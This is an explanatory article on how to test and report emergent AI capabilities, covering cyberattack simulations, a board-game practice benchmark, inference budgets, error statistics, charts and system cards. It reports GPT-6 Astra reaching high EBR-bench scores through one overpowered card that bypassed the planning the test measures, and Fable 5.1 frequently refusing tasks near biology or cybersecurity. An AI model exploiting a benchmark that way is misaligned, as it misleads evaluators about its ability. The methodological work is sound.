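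On the harder of two such simulations, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. With only ten attempts per model, a real difference is hard to distinguish from chance. If Mythos Preview and one other model were equally capable, and 3 of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview 11% of the time. The evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable is stronger than this suggests because several other models also failed every attempt.

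The review leaves open whether the skill was a by-product of general progress or the result of training on cyberattacks. The cybersecurity index would rise in either case. Comparing a model's lead on that index with its lead on the general one would provide some evidence, since a broad improvement should raise both. A much larger lead in cybersecurity would suggest a cause specific to that field, though not necessarily targeted training.

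The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. Epoch AI looked at published records of serious flaws from 21 organisations. The number of records was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after selected companies gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than a more capable model. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

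Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily audited, and other AI tools had already scanned it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those earlier tools. This is only weak evidence against a great leap in capability, because code that many tools have already searched may have few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws, but that it was unclear how large a practical advance it offered at a fixed budget. Its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

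A controlled test could settle the question. Evaluators would give the old and new models the same code, budget and software. Reviewers would check the reported flaws without knowing which model found them, and the evaluators would then count the confirmed flaws that only one model found. The test should include some code that nobody has scanned before.

### Learning a board game through practice

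Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves at an unfamiliar task by practising it. The model plays *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which players explore a wilderness and complete objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and it is almost entirely card-based, so poor vision should not hold them back. An experienced person takes 2 to 4 hours to play through the tested part once.

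Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the game ten times and can take notes. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the model's score is the better of its last two results, out of 21 possible objectives. Notes are essential because the software regularly replaces the record of earlier play with a summary when the record becomes too long.

At first, models showed no ability to improve at a board game with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started higher. The models also didn't improve at limiting "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took on 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

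Epoch AI also gave the models an expert's strategy guide, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives. The models could therefore make some use of good notes but did not write such notes themselves. This design is useful for any test of learning because it separates a failure to write good notes from a failure to use them. A later, more explicit guide had a larger effect, so some of the remaining failures had been due to the first guide.

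Ou and Yen's *EBR-bench update* (2026) attributes a sharp rise in GPT-6 Astra's score to one overpowered card, with which the model achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Finding the card was an achievement, and the best human player had used it too, but it let the model avoid most of the planning that the benchmark was supposed to measure. Epoch AI banned the card in September. Because changing a test after seeing a result is risky, Epoch AI also ran several other strong models with and without the ban and found no significant effect on their scores.

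A high score still does not show learning. To measure that, Epoch AI runs each model under a second condition, with only two playthroughs and an instruction to score as high as possible at once:

learning score = best of the last 2 of 10 playthroughs − best of 2 with no practice

This rules out two other explanations. A model that is simply better at the game, or that remembers something about it from training, improves in both conditions. Neither condition gives the model more chances to be lucky, because both use the better of two attempts.

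By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models 2 to 3. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

The finding is a good candidate for an emergent capability because earlier models showed no learning on the same kind of test, and the control condition rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Epoch AI now runs each condition only about five times, however, so sampling error could explain small gains. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 objectives (an invented figure), the standard error of a learning score would be 1.9. A gain of 5 objectives would be clearly distinguishable from sampling error, but a gain of 2 would not.

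Developers may still have trained their models on similar tasks, such as keeping notes during long games. That training would raise the learning score even if the models knew nothing about *Earthborne Rangers*. Users would still benefit, but the result would be evidence of better training rather than an unplanned effect of scale. A second obscure game with different rules would test whether the skill carries over.

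The comparison with people also needs care. Thirteen of the 15 people Epoch AI recruited stayed in the study, and their learning scores compare their last two playthroughs with their first two. The participants knew that the early playthroughs did not count, which may have lowered their starting scores and exaggerated their learning. The models had no such advantage, so this bias would make them look worse relative to people than they are.

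The audit organisation Generality Labs criticised the benchmark for limiting what models could show, and recommended more playthroughs and regular reorganisation of notes. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because they were expensive and made little difference. Longer runs may be worth trying again now that some models learn between playthroughs, since a model still improving after 10 could look much stronger after 18.

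### Inference budget as a second axis

A frontier model's performance depends on its inference budget, including the tokens, attempts and working time it is allowed during the test. A larger budget can raise a model's score above a capability threshold without any change to its parameters. For example, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. If the threshold is 50%, the model counts as having the capability when it gets seven attempts and a program can recognise the correct result, but not when it gets only one attempt. Pass@k measures the effect of additional attempts, and the effects of tokens and time need to be measured too.

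The scores in this table are invented, but they show why two models need testing at more than one budget:

| Tokens per attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 6% |
| 10 million | 12% | 35% |
| 100 million | 15% | 62% |

At a budget of 1 million tokens, the two models score nearly the same. If an evaluator tested the older model at 10 million tokens when it came out and the newer one at 100 million a year later, the score would appear to jump from 12% to 62%. Rerunning the older model at 100 million tokens raises its score by only 3 points, so nearly all of the jump required the newer model. But the newer model scores only 35% at 10 million tokens, so it needs the larger budget too. The new capability is making use of a long attempt, which an evaluator would miss by testing at a single budget or by plotting scores against release date.

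For its cybersecurity index, Epoch AI used only those results from AISI's simulated attacks that came from runs with 100 million tokens. It made an exception for GPT-4o, which AISI had run with 10 million, because that model had stopped improving long before it reached the limit. A smaller budget is fair for an old model if more tokens would not have helped. METR similarly checks whether each model had enough tokens before it publishes a time horizon.

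Letting a model keep more tokens in context can lower its score. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI compared a limit of 250,000 tokens before compaction with a limit close to each model's full context window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Any single setting would therefore have favoured one of them, and switching both from the lower limit to the higher one would shift the gap between them by 25 points, or about 5 of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI first tried both settings on every model and kept the better score, then returned to 250,000 tokens for all except the Fable models, the only ones that clearly benefited from a higher limit.

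When people and models work together, a benchmark can measure progress by working time. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Comparing the time needed for the same result avoids the need to judge how much a given gain in the program's speed is worth. However, this comparison measures how much the model helps a person, so it can't show what the model would achieve alone.

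For a frontier benchmark, it makes sense to test at three or more budgets, each several times larger than the last, until the score stops rising or the money runs out. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do. Evaluators should also rerun at least one older model at every budget while its developer still offers it. Once the developer withdraws it, outsiders can't find out whether it would have passed the new test with a larger budget. For version 1.1, METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models in its original data, partly because some were no longer available.

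## Reporting the results

Once a developer withdraws a model, the published record is the only evidence of what it could do. In August 2026, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the fifteen models it had used or mentioned and found that ten were no longer available. The paper also re-examined seven of its own claims and assumptions and found that only one was still strongly supported. It found the problems without new data because it had kept its raw results.

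A claim of emergence needs more detailed reporting than a single score does, because it covers a series of models and often a forecast.

### What to publish

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every model tested, with its scale and training recipe | Find gaps in the ladder, and check whether anything besides scale changed |
| Every task tried, including those without a jump | Work out how many jumps chance alone would produce |
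| Every raw answer, with the probabilities of the options | Apply a different score, and find good answers that the grader rejected |
| The exact prompts, including discarded ones | Check whether the format held the small models back |
| The seed and score of each training run | See whether the runs split into successes and failures |
| At least two scores for the same questions | Check whether the scoring rule made the jump |
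| The floor, and how the evaluator measured it | Tell a weak ability from guessing |
| Intervals, with the method behind them | Judge how flat the flat stretch was |
| The inference budget | Tell a better model from a longer attempt |
| Forecasts dated before the test of the largest model | Judge whether the rise was a surprise |

Evaluators regret not keeping raw answers more often than any other item. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a problem with DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. When staff read the model's failed attempts, they found that some valid programs had failed hidden tests written for one particular solution. Nobody could have discovered this from the score of 67.4%.

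The record should also show which model produced each answer. Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so the testing company Vals AI let two other Claude models take over when it refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the substitutes took over on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% if those tasks counted as failures. The higher score might matter to a customer, but a claim about what Fable 5.1 itself can do has to rest on the lower one, which still doesn't separate refusals from inability.

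Test conditions can matter as much as prompts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Token use also varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model used 275 million output tokens on the company's test suite, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million.

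An evaluator can prove that nothing changed after the results came in by publishing a checksum of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) did this for its questions, answer keys, prompts and grading programs. A developer can also publish a checksum of a forecast to commit to it in public and reveal it later.

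Some material, such as successful answers to questions about weapons, is too dangerous to publish. For such material, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends giving the details to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report.

### Questions that share a passage

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text. A model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The usual standard error ignores this and comes out too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* corrects it with a clustered standard error:

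SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × (sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i and s̄ the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

The effect can be large, as these results from Anthropic's models show:

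| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error, points | Clustered error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H, reading | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM, maths in several languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The clustered standard error on DROP is about three times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A report should therefore give the number of groups of related questions next to the number of questions.

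Questions generated from one template also form a group, as do paraphrases of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by repeatedly drawing new samples from its own results to see how much the average varies. Each draw either includes a question with all its paraphrases or leaves them all out. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

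For a claim about model size, each training run is also a group, because the same random seed affects all its answers. Suppose three runs at one size score 22%, 26% and 30%. The average is 26% with a standard error of 2.3 points, but with only three runs the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, from 16% to 36%. Adding questions would not narrow it much. Some papers report the range from the lowest run to the highest, but *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) rightly warns that this range is neither a confidence interval nor a significance test.

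Small tests need a different formula for confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard method suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but fails on small, specialised ones. It fails worst when scores are near zero, where a search for emergence begins. If a model answers 0 of 50 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known exactly. The Wilson interval, a common replacement, runs from 0% to 7%.

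### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, part of the uncertainty cancels, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Miller's paper recommends computing the difference on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions.

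Here is an invented example with 400 unrelated questions:

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 180 | 20 |
| Smaller model wrong | 40 | 160 |

The smaller model scores 50% and the larger one 55%. If we treat these as scores from separate tests, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval from −2 to 12. The paired standard error is only 1.9 points, because the 340 questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. The interval then runs from 1 to 9, which excludes zero.

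Pairing helps little when the smaller model gets every question wrong, because its scores don't vary and there is no shared variation for pairing to cancel. It is most useful once models have begun to succeed, when it can show whether scores are still rising between adjacent models on the curve. The report should also state how many questions changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. A net gain of 20 questions could come from 20 improvements or from 120 improvements and 100 losses, and only the first looks like a model that has added a skill without losing others.

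Charts often leave error bars unlabelled, so readers can't tell what they show. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and explains why bars of one standard error mislead. If two such bars of equal length just touch, a reader may take the difference as established, but with independent scores, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Bars that show 95% confidence intervals, with a label giving the method, avoid this misunderstanding.

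### Correcting for many tasks

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Across 200 tasks with no real change, it will produce an average of ten false findings, and the chance of at least one is almost 100% if the tasks are independent. A paper that shows only the ten best charts can therefore look convincing even though nothing changed on any task.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tasks. With 200 tasks, a result needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing changed) of 0.00025 or less. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings below 5%, but it also misses many real changes.

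The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is usually a better choice for a broad search. It aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported ones at 5% or less:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05 / 200.
3. Find the last one that is within its limit, and report that task and every task above it in the list.

Suppose 14 of the 200 tasks have p-values below 0.05, and the smallest six are these invented ones:

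| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.00120 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |
| 6 | 0.00400 | 0.00025 | 0.00150 |

Without a correction the evaluator would report 14 tasks. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five.

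A correction for multiple tests has to count everything the evaluator tried. Two hundred tasks with three scores each make 600 tests, even if the report mentions only one score. If a program can generate new questions, rerunning the tests on them is more convincing than any correction. Each false finding has only about a one in twenty chance of passing a second test at the same significance level, so if there were ten, most reruns would leave none or one.

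Scores on nearly every task improve somewhat as models get larger, so a significance test against "no change" will also pick out tasks that improve steadily. To find jumps, it is better to test whether the large model's score falls outside the range forecast from the smaller models, and to apply the correction to those p-values.

### How the chart changes the curve

Take an invented ladder of seven models, each with twice the compute of the one before, that score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%. The same numbers can look like very different findings:

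| How one draws the chart | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Linear compute axis | A straight line |
| Logarithmic compute axis | Nearly flat, then steep |
| Both axes logarithmic | A straight line |
| Logarithmic compute axis, without the models at 16% and 32% | One leap from 8% to 64% |
| Logarithmic compute axis, only the four smallest models, scores from 0 to 8% | Nearly flat, then steep, with the bend much further left |

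On this ladder, the score is exactly proportional to compute, and the jump appears only because the logarithmic axis compresses large amounts of compute. The logarithmic axis is still useful because it matches how developers decide to increase compute, which is by multiples. On a linear axis, the four smallest models would also all sit in the first eighth of the chart. But where the curve seems to bend depends on where the chart ends, which is a good reason to locate emergence with a stated threshold.

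A fair default plot has a logarithmic compute axis, a score axis from 0% to 100%, a line at the guessing rate, and a dot for each model. It is better not to connect dots that are far apart, because the line would suggest data that nobody collected. A second panel with a logarithmic score axis shows progress at very low scores. Since a score of zero can't be plotted on that axis, the panel can show the upper end of its interval instead.

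If an axis must be shortened to fit the space, the caption should mention it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 notes under one set of charts that the axes are cut off and that this makes the differences between bars look larger than they are.

### What guidance and system cards disclose

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed official guidance. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to record each change to a prompt, why they made it and what effect it had, as well as the settings they discarded. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, the company that ran the model and the exact version of the test code. The guidance calls preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their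 experiments before they start work with the model.

NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions to refine the prompt and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a 200-question test, that leaves 40 to 60 questions for the final score, which gives a standard error of 6 to 8 points for a score near 50%. NAAIMES notes in a footnote that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. Detecting emergence requires a precise final score, so it makes sense to reverse the proportions or generate more questions.

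The guidance doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret results, so it has no advice on ladders or forecasts. Official practice in general is still new. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was open for comment until March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent methods are only starting to appear.

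System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, vary in how much they reveal. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 is fairly open about the number of attempts behind its scores. Unless noted otherwise, each capability score is an average over five trials at maximum reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the models had 10 or 15 trials per task, and the card reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points and compares its results with the public leaderboard. It also describes an instruction that reduced unrequested edits on a coding benchmark. Anthropic left that instruction out of the reported runs to keep the official test unchanged.

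The main results table is reported less carefully. The best score in each row is in bold, without intervals, and competitors' figures come from their own publications or from leaderboards. The training section names the kinds of data used but gives neither the number of parameters nor the compute, so outsiders can't use the card to link any gain to scale.

The card places the model on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scores 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0), and its predecessor, Opus 5, scores 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1). Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview raised the trend line once, in April, but did not speed up later progress.

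That reading is possible, but five months of releases is very little data for telling a shift from a steeper slope when each interval is about 10 points wide. The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic computed them by refitting the index on random subsets of 80% of the benchmarks, and for a plain average, the spread across such subsets is only half the ordinary standard error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a public change log. It also separates the tests that decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold from those included for information, which makes it harder to change afterwards which results count. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists a section on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. OpenAI and Anthropic now both track progress on private variants of this index, and Anthropic warns that its values are not directly comparable even with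 Epoch AI's.

A useful threshold is a number set in advance. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the next risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without such a number, a developer can explain away each small increase, and no result will count as showing that the capability has emerged.

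### Three strengths of claim

Much confusion about emergence comes from wording that goes further than the evidence. Three common claims need increasing amounts of it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The score rose from X to Y" | Two models, the same questions and conditions, and a paired interval that excludes zero |
| "The capability appeared between these two scales" | A ladder with several models at the floor and at least two above a threshold fixed beforehand, several seeds, two scores, several prompt formats and a check for leaked questions |
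| "The rise could not have been forecast" | All of that, plus dated forecasts from the smaller models by the best available methods, all of which failed |

Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, up from 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the gain is too large to be noise. It doesn't establish emergence, because the two models' training differed in unknown ways.

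The Delphi ladder comes closer to supporting a claim about scale, but it has only one run at the largest scale, so the range is uncertain. The strongest claim, that small models could not predict the rise on GSM8K, would have been false, because a hinted forecast from the small models came close to the true score.

Even when every forecast fails, it is more accurate to name the methods and write that they did not forecast the rise when applied to models below this scale.

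### A sample report

Everything in this example is invented, including the models, the task and the results.

*Reading bus timetables in the Heron ladder*

The claim is that, in models trained with the Heron recipe, the ability to answer questions about a bus timetable appeared between 8 × 10²⁰ and 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The models come in seven sizes, with three training runs per size. All runs used 20 tokens per parameter and the same mixture of web text and code. The appendix lists the seeds.

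The test consists of 250 timetables with four questions each, which a program generated after training had ended. Answers are times, such as 14:35. Each model answered every question once in each of five prompt formats, with two worked examples, no written reasoning and a limit of 20 tokens. A model that always gave the most common time would score 1.0%.

| Compute (10²⁰ FLOP) | Exact match in each run | Average | Log probability of the correct answer |
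|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8%, 1.1%, 0.9% | 0.9% | −6.1 |
| 2 | 1.0%, 0.9%, 1.2% | 1.0% | −5.6 |
| 4 | 1.3%, 1.0%, 1.2% | 1.2% | −5.0 |
| 8 | 2.1%, 1.6%, 3.0% | 2.2% | −4.3 |
| 16 | 9.5%, 31.0%, 14.2% | 18.2% | −2.9 |
| 32 | 52.1%, 47.4%, 55.0% | 51.5% | −1.2 |
| 64 | 70.3%, 68.8%, 72.6% | 70.6% | −0.6 |

The plan for measuring the rise, dated before any test, set a threshold of 20% and specified a comparison between 8 × 10²⁰ and 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The average rose by 49 points (95% interval 40 to 58, treating each training run as one observation). The study tried twelve tasks, all shown in the appendix. The p-value for this task is about 0.002, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.004.

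The log probability also improved fastest between 8 × 10²⁰ and 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain the rise. The rise appeared in every prompt format, with the average score going from below 3% at the lower of these two scales to above 44% at the higher. At 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, one run passed the threshold and two did not, so the emergence point depends partly on the seed.

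Before testing the three largest model sizes, the team published two forecasts of accuracy at 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on the four smallest sizes. A power law in log accuracy gave 3%, and a hinted forecast gave 44%, with an interval of 25% to 61%. The measured accuracy was 51.5%, so the team does not claim that the rise was unpredictable.

Limits: the ladder covers one training recipe and one kind of timetable. The prompts, all 105,000 answers and the grading program are public.
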